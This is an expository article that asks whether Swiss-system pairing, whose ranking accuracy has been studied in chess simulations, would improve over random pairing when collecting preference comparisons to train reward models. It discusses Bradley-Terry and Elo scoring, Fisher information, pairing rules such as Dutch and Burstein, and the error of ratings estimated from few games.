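# Swiss-system pairing for collecting preference data: does its accuracy in chess carry over to reward models?

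## Background: Swiss pairing, ratings and reward models

A Swiss-system tournament has a fixed number of rounds, eliminates no one, and pairs competitors whose running scores are equal or close. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, trace the format to Julius Müller, a Swiss teacher, and a chess tournament of 1895. Organisers of chess, bridge and e-sports events use it when the field is too large for a round robin, in which every competitor plays every other once. Simulations suggest that it ranks players accurately for the number of games it takes.

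Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, proposed using the Swiss format in training AI models. Developers pay annotators to say which of two model outputs is better, then use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Suppose a team has 200 prompts, eight answers from a language model to each prompt, and money for 2,400 comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair would take 5,600 comparisons, and the team can afford only 12 per prompt. Teams usually pick the pairs at random. A three-round Swiss tournament of eight answers also takes 12 comparisons, but the results of each round determine the pairs in the next.

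### A tournament of eight items

The international chess federation's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (FIDE, 2025) require the organiser to announce the number of rounds beforehand and forbid two players from meeting twice. In general, players with the same score play each other. The other rules mostly deal with odd numbers of players and who gets the white pieces.

In this example, a judge who never makes a mistake compares eight items, A to H, where A is the best and H the worst. No item has a score yet in round 1, so the organiser pairs them at random.

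| Round | Pairs (winner first) | Scores after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–E, B–C, D–G, F–H | 1 point: A, B, D, F; 0 points: C, E, G, H |
| 2 | A–D, B–F, C–E, G–H | 2 points: A, B; 1 point: C, D, F, G; 0 points: E, H |
| 3 | A–B, C–D, F–G, E–H | 3 points: A; 2 points: B, C, F; 1 point: D, E, G; 0 points: H |

In round 2 the four winners play among themselves, and so do the four losers. In round 3 the ban on repeat pairings matters for the first time. A and B, with two points each, play each other, and so do E and H, with none. C, D, F and G have one point each. D has already beaten G, so they can't be paired again. This also rules out C–F, which would leave D and G to play each other. The organiser can choose between C–D with F–G and C–G with D–F, and the draw picked the first.

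Several items finish level. The Buchholz method, a common tie-break, ranks tied items by the sum of their opponents' scores, which gives the final order A, B, C, F, D, E, G, H. F, the sixth-best item, comes fourth because two of its three opponents were G and H. Of the 28 pairs, 26 are in the right order, so Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86. If the draw had paired C with G and D with F in the last round, D would have finished on two points and F on one, and no item would have outscored a better one. So even with a perfect judge, the middle of the table depends partly on chance in the pairing. Csató and Sziklai cite a similar result by Dinh and colleagues, that with eight players, three rounds and no upsets, only the first and last places are sure to be right.

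Nothing in the procedure is specific to chess. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, applied it to 150 documents with a language model as the judge. The researchers shuffled documents with equal win counts, started from the bottom of the table, and paired each document with the one closest in wins that it had not yet met. Sometimes a document sat out a round because no legal opponent remained. Each round took at most 75 comparisons, compared with 11,175 for a full round robin.

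### Pairing and scoring

The Swiss system is a rule for deciding who plays whom. How to turn the results into a ranking is a separate decision, and Csató and Sziklai treat these as the two main design choices in any Swiss event. The scoring method can be counting wins, as in the example, keeping Elo ratings, or fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at the end. If a study changes the pairing and the scoring method at once, a better ranking may be due entirely to the scoring method.

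The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a latent strength, an unobserved number that determines how often it wins. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. Zermelo described the model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Unlike a raw win count, this accounts for the opposition each item faced. It can fail when there is little data. In the example, A never lost, so the likelihood keeps rising as A's strength, a, grows, and no finite estimate exists without an extra constraint.

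An Elo rating uses nearly the same curve on another scale, but updates after each result. A player with a lead of D points has the expected score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

and after a game with result S (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) the rating changes by K × (S − E). FIDE (2023) generally sets K at 40 for newcomers, at 20 for players below 2400 and at 10 for those who have reached 2400. A player 100 points weaker than the opponent has an expected score of 0.36, so with K = 20 a win brings 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points. A 400-point lead means an expected score of 0.91 by the formula and 0.92 in FIDE's printed table, which the federation uses in practice; FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describe the formula as a close approximation. One unit of Bradley-Terry strength corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

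Elo ratings depend on the order of the results, which matters in short tournaments. If two items start at 1000 with K = 20 and each beats the other once, the one that won first ends at 999.4 and the other at 1000.6. The effect is tiny here, but some Swiss designs, including those of Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, also use the ratings to choose later pairings. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same results does not depend on their order.

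### Why close pairs are informative

The statistical argument for Swiss pairing is based on Fisher information, which measures how much we can expect to learn from one comparison about the strength gap between two items. For a win-or-lose result, it equals the squared rate at which the win probability p changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is too. It is 0.25 for two items of equal strength, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.105 at a gap of 2. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare this to chess, where we learn little about either player from a game between the world champion and a beginner.

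Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 means paying for about 16 comparisons if the items are equal, 20 if the gap is 1, 38 if it is 2, and more than 220 if it is 4. Most of the benefit of close pairs therefore comes from avoiding very lopsided ones, since moving from a gap of 1 to an even match saves only about a fifth of the comparisons.

The organiser also has to find the close pairs first. In the eight-item example, opponents stood on average 2.5 places apart in the true order in each of the first two rounds and 1.5 places apart in round 3, so a tournament this short makes most of its comparisons before the pairings become closer.

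### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference data valuable. In the standard pipeline, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons, train a reward model on them, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that comparisons are popular because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Automatic checkers can now supply the reward for much of mathematics and programming, and AI judges often replace annotators, but Liu and colleagues think subjective tasks still need human feedback.

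Swiss pairing needs either a pool of several answers to each prompt or annotators who will compare answers to different prompts. In the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two models answered each prompt, so there was only one possible pair. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the compilers kept the three judgments that agreed best. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) instead describes sampling several answers per prompt, filtering them for diversity and having annotators compare them on a five-level scale.

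To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. Training lowers the loss

−ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards in place of strengths. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A training step closely resembles an Elo update, since both apply a correction proportional to the actual result minus the predicted one. But while an Elo update changes two ratings, a training step changes weights that every answer shares, so it also changes the scores of answers that no annotator has seen.

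A reward model must score answers it has not seen, whereas a tournament ranks a fixed list. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the data available for the two tasks. A public chatbot leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, N answers typically get N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears once. That is too few to estimate a separate strength for each answer, so the reward model has to learn which features of an answer people like. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge that a reward model must do more than order the annotated items.

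For a reward model, a good pair has an uncertain outcome and two answers that differ. When the model is linear in its features, Shen and colleagues write the information from one comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, multiplied by the outer product of the feature difference with itself. Two copies of the same answer are perfectly matched, but comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. A Swiss pairing rule considers only scores, so it does not account for how much the answers differ.

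### Three assumptions, and what transfer would mean

The argument for Swiss pairing first assumes that results are noisy only in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, with upsets common between close items and rare between distant ones. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that each annotator sees an answer's true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Inconsistent annotators do not by themselves refute this assumption. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, including 17 of the 29 pairs they had first called only slightly different. Independent repeats would agree just as often if every pair had an 80% favourite (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%), and the sample is small. A more serious problem for the assumption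 would be errors that also affect obvious pairs, such as misreadings and careless clicks. These errors also reduce the information that a close pair yields.

Preferences must also be transitive. If each item has a single strength, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then C cannot usually beat A. Such a cycle of results can still occur by chance, but Hamilton and colleagues note that under Bradley-Terry a cycle is exactly as likely in one direction as in the other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with 70% probability each, that cycle has a 34% chance and its reverse a 3% chance, which no set of strengths can reproduce. Annotators could easily produce such a pattern. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that a reward model combines into one number. If three people weigh these qualities differently and rank the answers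 ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Finally, each item needs a fixed strength. A chess player's strength is roughly fixed over one tournament. A written answer doesn't change either, but if the goal is to evaluate the model that wrote it, the answer is only one sample, and a good model sometimes writes a bad answer. The model also changes at each training step. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between ranking models, which compare a fixed collection of items with static scores, and RLHF, where the answers are newly generated and their value depends on the prompt.

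Swiss pairing would carry over to preference data if it outperformed random pairing there with the same annotation budget and scoring method. The improvement would also have to be large enough to justify the delay, since each Swiss round needs the results of the previous one, while a team can send out random pairs all at once. For leaderboards and other fixed lists, a more accurate ranking is enough, but a reward model trained on Swiss pairs must predict preferences between new answers better than one trained on equally many random pairs.

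## Chess: how well a Swiss tournament ranks its players

Nobody knows the true order of strength in a real chess tournament, so researchers measure accuracy by simulation. They give every player a strength, draw each result at random with odds that depend on the two players' strengths, and check how closely the final table matches the order of those strengths. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) compared nine tournament formats this way, with 32 players. The Swiss system gave the most accurate full ranking when the number of matches was equal.

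### Swiss against knockout and group formats

Sziklai and colleagues ran a million simulations under each of six models of the winning chances. Three models used real Elo ratings, from the 2017 chess World Cup, football's 2017/18 Champions League and a 2017 tennis tournament in Monte Carlo. In the other three, the odds depended only on how far apart two players stood in the true order:

P(A beats B) = 0.5 + skill × (rank of B − rank of A) / 100.

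With skill set to 1, the best player beats the second-best 51% of the time and beats the worst player 81% of the time. With skill set to 10, the best player beats the second-best 60% of the time and never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower.

The main measure was the number of inversions, meaning pairs of players who finish in the wrong order. An ordinary knockout doesn't rank the players it eliminates, so the researchers had the losers play on for the lower places. Each player then had five matches, for a total of 80, the same number as in a five-round Swiss.

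| Model of winning chances | Chance that the Swiss has fewer inversions than the knockout |
|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 56% |
| Skill = 1 | 64% |
| Football ratings | 67% |
| Tennis ratings | 71% |
| Skill = 5 | 90% |
| Skill = 10 | 94% |

With chess ratings, a knockout orders the players at least as well as a Swiss in 44% of single tournaments, so the Swiss has an advantage, but it is easy to miss in any one event. The advantage grows with the differences in strength between players. Among the three sports, tennis had the least balanced field and the largest advantage for the Swiss, and chess had the smallest advantage.

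Sziklai and colleagues suggest that the Swiss system does better because it uses earlier results without penalizing a single loss as heavily as a knockout does. In their knockout, a player who loses in the first round and wins the next four matches finishes 17th, one place below a player who wins the first match and loses the next four. In a Swiss tournament, the first player would have four points and the second would have one.

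The Swiss system also beat every group-based format with the same number of matches under all six models. For example, a seven-round Swiss takes 112 matches, the same number as eight groups of four followed by knockouts.

Playing the same opponent again was a poor use of matches. A triple knockout, in which each pair of opponents plays three games, raises the total from 80 matches to 240 but reduced inversions by less than 8% in every model. Two parallel knockouts with different draws did better with only 160 matches. Extra games make it clearer which of two opponents is stronger, but a good player who meets a better one in round 1 still ends up in the lower half. Repeats are more useful once every pair has played. A second full round robin took another 496 matches and reduced inversions by about 15% with chess ratings and 40% with skill at 10.

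For annotation, this suggests paying for new pairs before asking more people about the same pair, if the aim is a ranking and the judges' errors are independent. Repeated judgments can still be worth the money for catching careless annotators, which the simulation doesn't include.

The Swiss system had little or no advantage in picking the winner. Sziklai and colleagues compared the average true rank of whoever finished first and found single and double knockouts about as good, especially with skill at 10. Their explanation is that the best player can always lose unexpectedly, so more matches help to order the whole field but don't necessarily help the favourite to come first. A team that only wants the best of several answers to a prompt therefore has less reason to use Swiss pairing than one that wants them all ranked.

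The Swiss tournaments in this study used no prior ratings. The first round was paired at random, and afterwards a program paired players by score, starting with the leaders. The other formats could use seeding, which spreads the strongest players across the draw. Seeding by the true order improved those formats by up to 10%. When the seeding had errors as large as those in six real chess events, the gain was at most 3%, and the Swiss system stayed ahead.

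A million runs per model make random error in the simulation negligible, but the models may not resemble real competitions. They have no draws and no advantage for moving first, and every player tries equally hard in every match. They also assume that if A is the favourite against B, and B against C, then A's chance of beating C is at least as high as A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. Sziklai and colleagues list draws and non-transitive preferences as open questions.

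One way real chess departs from the model is that half the players have an extra game with the white pieces when the number of rounds is odd. Csató (2024) found in *Most Swiss-system tournaments are unfair* that these players scored significantly more. An annotator who tends to prefer whichever answer comes first would create a similar bias.

### Choosing opponents within a score group

After two rounds of a 32-player tournament, about 16 players have one win and one loss. Pairing players with equal scores doesn't determine which of them should meet, so chess organisers use ratings to decide. FIDE's *General Handling Rules for Swiss Tournaments* (2025) require a measure of every participant's strength before round 1. This is usually a rating, but if a player has no reliable one, the chief arbiter must estimate their strength. Players receive numbers in order of strength, and these numbers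 determine their order within each score group.

There are three main rules for turning that order into pairs. In the Dutch system, which is the standard at major tournaments, the upper half of the group plays the lower half, with the top player of one half facing the top player of the other. The Burstein system pairs the strongest player with the weakest, the second-strongest with the second-weakest, and so on. Organisers of the Chess Olympiads use it for team pairings. The Monrad system, common in Denmark and Norway, pairs neighbours. For a group of eight, numbered from the highest rating to the lowest, the pairs are:

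| Rule | Pairs in a group of eight |
|---|---|
| Monrad | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Dutch | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 |
| Burstein | 1–8, 2–7, 3–6, 4–5 |

Some of these players may have already played each other, or the group may have an odd number of members. FIDE's rules then require the organiser to rearrange the lower half or, if necessary, move a player into the next score group.

*Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner, 2021) compared these rules in simulation. A revised version (Sauer, Cseh and Lenzner, 2024) appeared in the *Journal of Quantitative Analysis in Sports*. The standard setting had 32 players, seven rounds and 100,000 simulated tournaments. The researchers drew true strengths evenly from 1400 to 2200 Elo points and took the odds of a win, draw or loss from a model fitted to almost four million real games. They also tried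 two random rules, one that pairs players at random within the score group and one that pairs each player in the upper half with a random player from the lower half.

Sauer and colleagues report that Burstein ranked the players best, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.671. Random pairing across the two halves averaged 0.654, Dutch 0.634, and a program that follows FIDE's official Dutch rules 0.633. Random pairing within the whole group did worse than Dutch, and Monrad was by far the worst. Of the 496 pairs of players, Burstein left about 82 in the wrong order and Dutch about 91.

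The pairing rules ranked in the same order for other ranges and distributions of player strength. Burstein's advantage over the official Dutch program was much larger when strengths spanned 400 points instead of 800. In the narrower field, the result of nearly every Dutch pairing is hard to predict, while Burstein still produces some games with a clear favourite.

### Why distant opponents gave a better ranking

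This seems to conflict with the statistical argument for Swiss pairing, which is that even matches are the most informative. Monrad creates the closest matches, but its rankings were the least accurate.

Sauer and colleagues attribute the difference to upsets, in which the weaker player wins. Tournaments with more upsets ended with less accurate tables, and upsets are more common between close opponents. Consistent with this, pairing rules with larger strength gaps between opponents had more accurate tables. But among tournaments that all used the Dutch rule, larger gaps went with slightly less accurate tables.

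Strength gaps can also be large because of unlucky results in earlier rounds. If a strong player has lost two games by bad luck, the player's score group contains people of very different strengths, and any pairing within it will look lopsided. Sauer and colleagues therefore divided the total strength gap of a pairing by the largest total that any permitted pairing could have produced, and called the result the normalised strength difference. It rose with the accuracy of the final table, both among tournaments using the same pairing rule and between rules.

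The choice of opponents strongly affects how accurate the ranking is, even when the stronger player wins every game. Take the group of eight from the table, and suppose that the ratings give the true order and that each place of difference adds 5 percentage points to the stronger player's chance of winning, as in the model of Sziklai and colleagues with skill at 5. After one round the four winners stand above the four losers, which puts 16 pairs of players in order. If there are no upsets, Dutch and Burstein pairings put players 1 to 4 above players 5 to 8, so all 16 pairs are right. Monrad pairings put 1, 3, 5 and 7 above 2, 4, 6 and 8, so 6 of the 16 are wrong.

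Each upset then adds as many wrong pairs as there are places between the two opponents. The average number of wrong pairs is 3.8 with Burstein, 4.3 with random pairing across the halves, 4.8 with Dutch, 5.6 with random pairing in the whole group and 7.8 with Monrad. The five rules come in the same order in the full simulation. Tossing a coin for each game would give 8. Dutch and Burstein both produce an average of 1.2 upsets per round here, but under Burstein the most likely upset is between players 4 and 5, which adds the fewest wrong pairs.

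So a game can be informative about two players and still do little to improve the ranking. The game between players 1 and 2 is a good test of which of them is better, but it provides no evidence about whether player 2 is better than player 5. Player 5 still ranks above player 2 after the round, because player 5 beat player 6 and a win counts the same against any opponent.

Monrad pairings might do less damage if players were ranked with a Bradley-Terry fit, which accounts for the strength of their opponents. Sauer and colleagues did not test this. They ranked players by points and tie-breaks, so their result reflects both the pairing and the scoring, and it may not hold for a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons rather than point totals.

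All five rules pair players with equal or similar scores, so they already avoid most games with an almost certain outcome. An organiser who counts points should prefer the larger gaps within that limit, but the result doesn't favour lopsided games in general.

### The role of ratings known beforehand

Dutch, Burstein and Monrad pairing all require an order of players within each score group. The simulation ordered players by rating, which was a good guide to strength. Each rating equaled the player's true strength plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 80 points for a player at 1400 and 40 points for a player at 2200. The ratings also helped to break ties in the final table.

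These settings imply that the rating list alone, before any games, agrees with the true order at a tau of about 0.84. The best tournament table reached 0.671, so the organiser in this simulation starts with a more accurate ranking than seven rounds of chess produce. That is acceptable in a chess tournament, where players compete for the places and would object to receiving them on the basis of old results. But it changes what Burstein's success means, because its pairings move the table towards the rating list. When a highly rated player and a low-rated one have the same score, the first has probably been unlucky and the second lucky. Burstein gives the unlucky player a weak opponent, and the resulting win lifts that player back towards their place on the rating list.

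The results for other strength ranges fit this explanation. Burstein's tau was 0.624 for players between 1000 and 1800 and 0.721 for players between 1800 and 2600, and in this simulation stronger players have more accurate ratings. Rating accuracy may not be the only cause, since draws also become more common as players get stronger.

New answers from a language model have no ratings. Without some other way to order the answers within a score group, such as a rough first scoring by another model, the Dutch, Burstein and Monrad rules all amount to random pairing within the group. That method came fourth of the five in the simulation, and its tau would probably have been lower still without ratings to break the final ties. The better chess rules are thus accurate partly because they use ratings from games the players had already played elsewhere, and an annotation team would have to obtain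 equivalent information about the answers.

### More rounds, and the middle of the table

A Swiss tournament can have any number of rounds up to a full round robin. With n players and no draws, about log₂ n rounds are enough to leave at most one player with a perfect score, or five rounds for 32 players and three for eight. Most chess tournaments have five or seven rounds.

Csató and Sziklai simulated team chess tournaments of 3 to 12 rounds for 32 teams and 3 to 9 rounds for 16 teams, with 40,000 runs per tournament design. More rounds made the ranking more accurate, but with diminishing returns. In the 16-team version, one team was 100 Elo points stronger than the other fifteen, which were all equal. It had a 71.5% chance of winning each match, but its chance of winning the tournament was not much higher than two in three in the examples they discuss. Raising that chance from 67% to 71%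 also raised the risk that the last round would have nothing at stake, from 3.3% to more than 5.6%. That risk matters only when there are spectators, so annotators can do as many rounds as the budget allows.

Sauer and colleagues found the same diminishing returns in individual chess. Burstein ranked players more accurately than the official Dutch program at every tournament length they tried except two rounds. They dismiss a two-round tournament as unrealistic, which is fair for chess, but an annotation budget can be small enough to allow only two rounds.

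Extra rounds are most needed in the middle of the table. Suppose that 32 players play five rounds without draws and always face opponents with the same score. Then one player finishes with five points, five with four, ten with three, ten with two, five with one and one with none. Of the 496 pairs of players, 110 are tied on points, and 90 of those are within the two groups of ten. The tie-break decides the order of tied players, so the ranking of the middle twenty depends heavily on it.

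Points can be misleading even when they differ, because players with similar scores may have faced very different opponents. Csató (2017), in *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament*, describes two players who finish level, one after a strong start and a decline, the other after a weak start and a recovery. The second has probably met weaker opponents, because each round pairs players whose scores are similar at the time. Some players try to draw or lose early for this reason. Organisers tolerate the flaw because it rarely affects who wins the tournament. That reason doesn't apply to a reward-model dataset, where the middling answers matter as much as the best one.

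Chess has two remedies for unequal opposition, changing the pairing and changing the scoring. FIDE's *Dubov System* (2025) pairs players whose earlier opponents had low ratings with highly rated opponents, so that average opponent ratings within a score group become more alike. According to its preface, a Swiss tournament can achieve this only approximately, and the method again relies on ratings. For scoring, Csató recommends a least-squares method, which finds the strengths whose differences best match the results and so gives more credit for a win against a strong opponent. This method needs no ratings and works for any set of comparisons that links all the items, so it is easier to use with annotators.

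### Swiss against random pairing

None of these studies compares Swiss pairing with picking pairs at random from the whole pool, which is the usual method in preference collection. Knockouts and group stages are alternatives to the Swiss system in sport, but annotation teams don't use them. Even the random rules that Sauer and colleagues tested paired players within score groups, so they were still Swiss rules.

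*The Swiss Tournament Model* (Hua, 2017), an undergraduate thesis, compared Swiss pairing with random pairing. Hua estimated Bradley-Terry strengths from about 26,000 debates between American high-school teams, then simulated tournaments of 64 teams with 3 to 9 rounds, running each setting 500 times. The Swiss version started with two random rounds, as debate tournaments do, and then paired teams with similar records. Random pairing gave the higher tau in tournaments of 3 to 6 rounds, and Swiss pairing did in those of 7 to 9. Averaged over all seven lengths, tau was 0.46 for Swiss pairing and 0.47 for random pairing. Hua found only "limited support" for the idea that Swiss pairing gives better results.

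The thesis deserves little weight on its own, because its results vary implausibly between settings. With random pairing, the best team went unbeaten in 4% of three-round tournaments and 94% of four-round ones, although an extra round can only make it harder to stay unbeaten. Perhaps each setting used a single draw of 64 teams for all 500 runs, in which case the differences in results are partly due to the teams drawn and not the pairing method.

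There is still good reason to expect a modest difference. The distribution of debate strengths looked much like a lognormal, which corresponds to Bradley-Terry strengths with a standard deviation of about 1. A random pair from such a field has an average Fisher information of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly even match. Pairing could therefore raise the information per comparison by at most 37%, and matches in the first rounds of a Swiss tournament are far from even. For Sauer and colleagues' field, which spanned 800 Elo points, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 64% if draws are left out. Hua also concluded that Swiss pairing helps more when strengths are widely dispersed. Several answers from the same model to the same prompt may well be closer in strength than the players in an open chess tournament, which would leave less to gain.

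Choosing pairs for the information they provide doesn't solve the problem in short tournaments either. In 2005, Glickman and Jensen proposed a method that picks the pairs expected to change the estimates of strength the most. According to Hua, it ranked players less accurately than the Swiss system after 4 and 8 rounds and more accurately after 16. Sauer and colleagues also report that it becomes better at 16 rounds, and note that almost all Swiss chess tournaments have fewer than 10. The method probably does worse in short tournaments because it relies on its current estimates of strength, which are still poor after a few games. With eight answers per prompt, even a full round robin takes only seven rounds.

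## Chess ratings from few games: the size of the error and what is proved

A short calculation shows how poor an estimate of strength is after a few games. Suppose a player of unknown strength plays n games, without draws, against opponents whose strength we know and who are exactly as good as the player. Each game is a coin toss with a Fisher information of 0.25, so n games supply n/4. The standard error of the estimate is one over the square root of the information, or 2/√n in Bradley-Terry units. One unit is about 174 Elo points, which gives

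standard error ≈ 347 / √n Elo points.

That is 116 points after nine games, a common length for a strong chess open, and 35 points after a hundred. Nine games allow only a few distinct results. The player wins four or five of them 49% of the time, which puts the estimate 39 points off, and any other result puts it at least 120 points off. After three games the smallest possible error is 120 points, and a quarter of the time there is no finite estimate because the player has won or lost all three.

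Draws reduce the error after nine games from 116 to 82 points if half the games are drawn and expected scores stay the same. Lopsided games increase it, from 116 to 201 points if every opponent is 400 points stronger or weaker. But when every game ends in a win or a loss, no pairing rule can reduce the error below 347/√n without outside information, because that formula already assumes perfectly even games.

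Other sources of error in a single event are small by comparison. Csató and Krumer (2024), in *Swiss-system chess tournaments and unfairness*, studied 28 top-level tournaments and found that an extra game with the white pieces was worth slightly more than 0.25 points. Over nine rounds that corresponds to about 19 Elo points.

### When the opponents are unknown too

Game results only show how strong a player is relative to the opponents. If the opponents' strengths are also estimated from a few games, the errors in those estimates carry over into the player's rating.

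In Bradley-Terry units, one game against a known, equal opponent measures a player's strength with a variance of 4. Now suppose that we know the opponent only through that opponent's other n − 1 games. Then the variance v of the measurement satisfies

v = 4 + v / (n − 1), so v = 4(n − 1) / (n − 2).

This increases the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/(n − 2)). The calculation assumes that all players are equally strong and that the field is so large that a player's opponents have no other opponents in common.

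| Games per player | Error with known opponents | Error with unknown opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 201 | 284 |
| 9 | 116 | 124 |
| 25 | 69 | 71 |
| 100 | 35 | 35 |

A ranking depends on the gap between two players' estimated ratings, and both estimates have errors. After nine games each, the standard error of the gap is about 175 points. If one player is truly 100 points stronger, the estimates rank them in the wrong order about 28% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 65 games per player.

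The annotation budget from the first section allows three comparisons per answer, which is far too few to rate individual answers under any pairing rule.

### Why the order of games affects Elo ratings

These figures apply to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the results at once. Butler (1997) explains in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* that the fit finds the strengths at which each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. Both numbers are sums over games, so the order of the games does not affect the fit.

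An Elo update uses the two players' ratings when the game ends, and later information about the opponent never changes it. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats a newcomer who is also rated 1500 but plays at a level of 2100. With K = 20, the player gains 10 points. If the newcomer's rating had already reached 2100, the player would gain 19.4.

In a short tournament where all items start with the same rating, the ratings stay close together and barely affect how many points a win adds. Over three rounds with K = 20, each win adds between 8.8 and 11.2 points and each loss subtracts about as much, so an item with more wins always ranks higher. Among items with equal wins, the Elo ranking depends on which opponents each item met and in what order. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos call this path dependence "problematic" in a Swiss tournament that also uses the ratings for pairing.

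### How much precision Swiss pairing adds

Butler simulated Swiss tournaments to see how precisely they measure teams' strengths. He compared them with the best possible set of games, but choosing that set requires knowing all the strengths in advance, which no organiser does. An efficiency of 0.84 means that this benchmark would need only 84% as many games as the design being tested for the same precision. He also simulated an adaptive design that re-estimates every strength after each game and picks the most informative next game.

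The table gives the results for 20 teams and 90 games, which is nine Swiss rounds. The last column, calculated from Butler's figures, compares the information per game in the Swiss tournament with that in a full round robin.

| Standard deviation of strengths, in Elo points | Efficiency of Swiss | Efficiency of adaptive design | Swiss information per game, relative to round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
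| 0 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.97 |
| 104 | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.839 | 0.851 | 1.02 |
| 347 | 0.692 | 0.685 | 1.20 |

The Swiss system did about as well as the far more elaborate adaptive design, and Butler recommends it for that reason. Both did worse than the benchmark when the teams differed widely in strength, because they had to use some games to find out which teams were strong.

The comparison with the round robin is more relevant to annotation, since randomly chosen pairs have, on average, the same mix of close and lopsided games. Random pairs would do somewhat worse per game than a round robin, because some teams would play more than others and the links between teams would be sparser. In that comparison, Swiss pairing gains only a few percent at a standard deviation of 174 points. Hua found roughly that spread among debate teams, which may be why the debate simulation showed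 no clear advantage for Swiss pairing. At 347 points the gain is substantial, but the simulated tournaments varied a lot at that spread and Butler ran only 100 per setting.

With only six teams and three rounds, the same calculation gives the Swiss system 3 to 5% less information per game than a round robin, depending on the spread in team strength. The loss is largest when all teams are equal, so it comes from the small number of links between teams. Pairing by score makes up for only part of it, even at the widest spread. Ranking eight answers in three rounds is a similar case.

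Butler also compared the usual Swiss table with a Bradley-Terry fit to the same results. Typically, 70 to 80% of the disagreements about a pair of teams arose because one team had more points but clearly weaker opponents. He suggests adding a sixth of the Buchholz score to the points, instead of using Buchholz only to break ties. In the eight-item example from the first section, this would reduce F's lead over D from one point to half a point. The change brought the table closer to the fit in almost all settings, but Butler did not measure agreement with the true order.

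### Pairing by expected information

Glickman and Jensen's *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (2005) proposes a pairing method that starts from a probability distribution over the players' strengths, which can include prior information such as ratings. For each possible game, the method calculates how much the result is expected to change that distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A matching algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the highest total expected change.

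A game ranks high on this measure if its outcome is uncertain and the gap in strength between the players is still poorly known. Two equally rated newcomers are therefore a better pair than two equally rated players with well-established ratings. Swiss pairing treats both pairs alike if the players' tournament scores are equal.

The method reportedly outperforms the Swiss system after 16 rounds, but this may not be an exact threshold. Csató and Krumer describe a simulation with 50 players and 16 rounds in which the method did better with both vague and informative prior information. If the next-shorter simulation had 8 rounds, as Hua's account suggests, the method could start to do better anywhere between 8 and 16 rounds. For 50 items, 16 rounds require 400 comparisons, about a third of all possible pairs.

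Butler's adaptive design also needed many games to work well. With 20 teams and the widest spread, its efficiency was 0.69 after nine games per team and 0.87 after 19. That many comparisons per item is feasible when ranking a few dozen systems with thousands of comparisons, but not when each answer gets only three.

### What the theorems cover

Even with a perfect judge, no pairing rule, including the Swiss system, can recover the complete order of eight items from three rounds in more than about one case in ten. This can be proved by counting, because eight items have 40,320 possible orders, while the twelve comparisons in three rounds, with two possible answers each, have only 4,096 possible sets of results. At least 16 comparisons are needed to guarantee the complete order.

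Choosing each pair based on earlier results can get close to that minimum. The sorting algorithm Quicksort does this and needs about 17 comparisons on average. It picks one item at random, compares all the others with it to split them into a better and a worse group, and then repeats the process within each group. If all the pairs have to be chosen before any results are known, only the full set of 28 guarantees the right order. Any two items might be neighbours in the true order, and only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours ranks higher.

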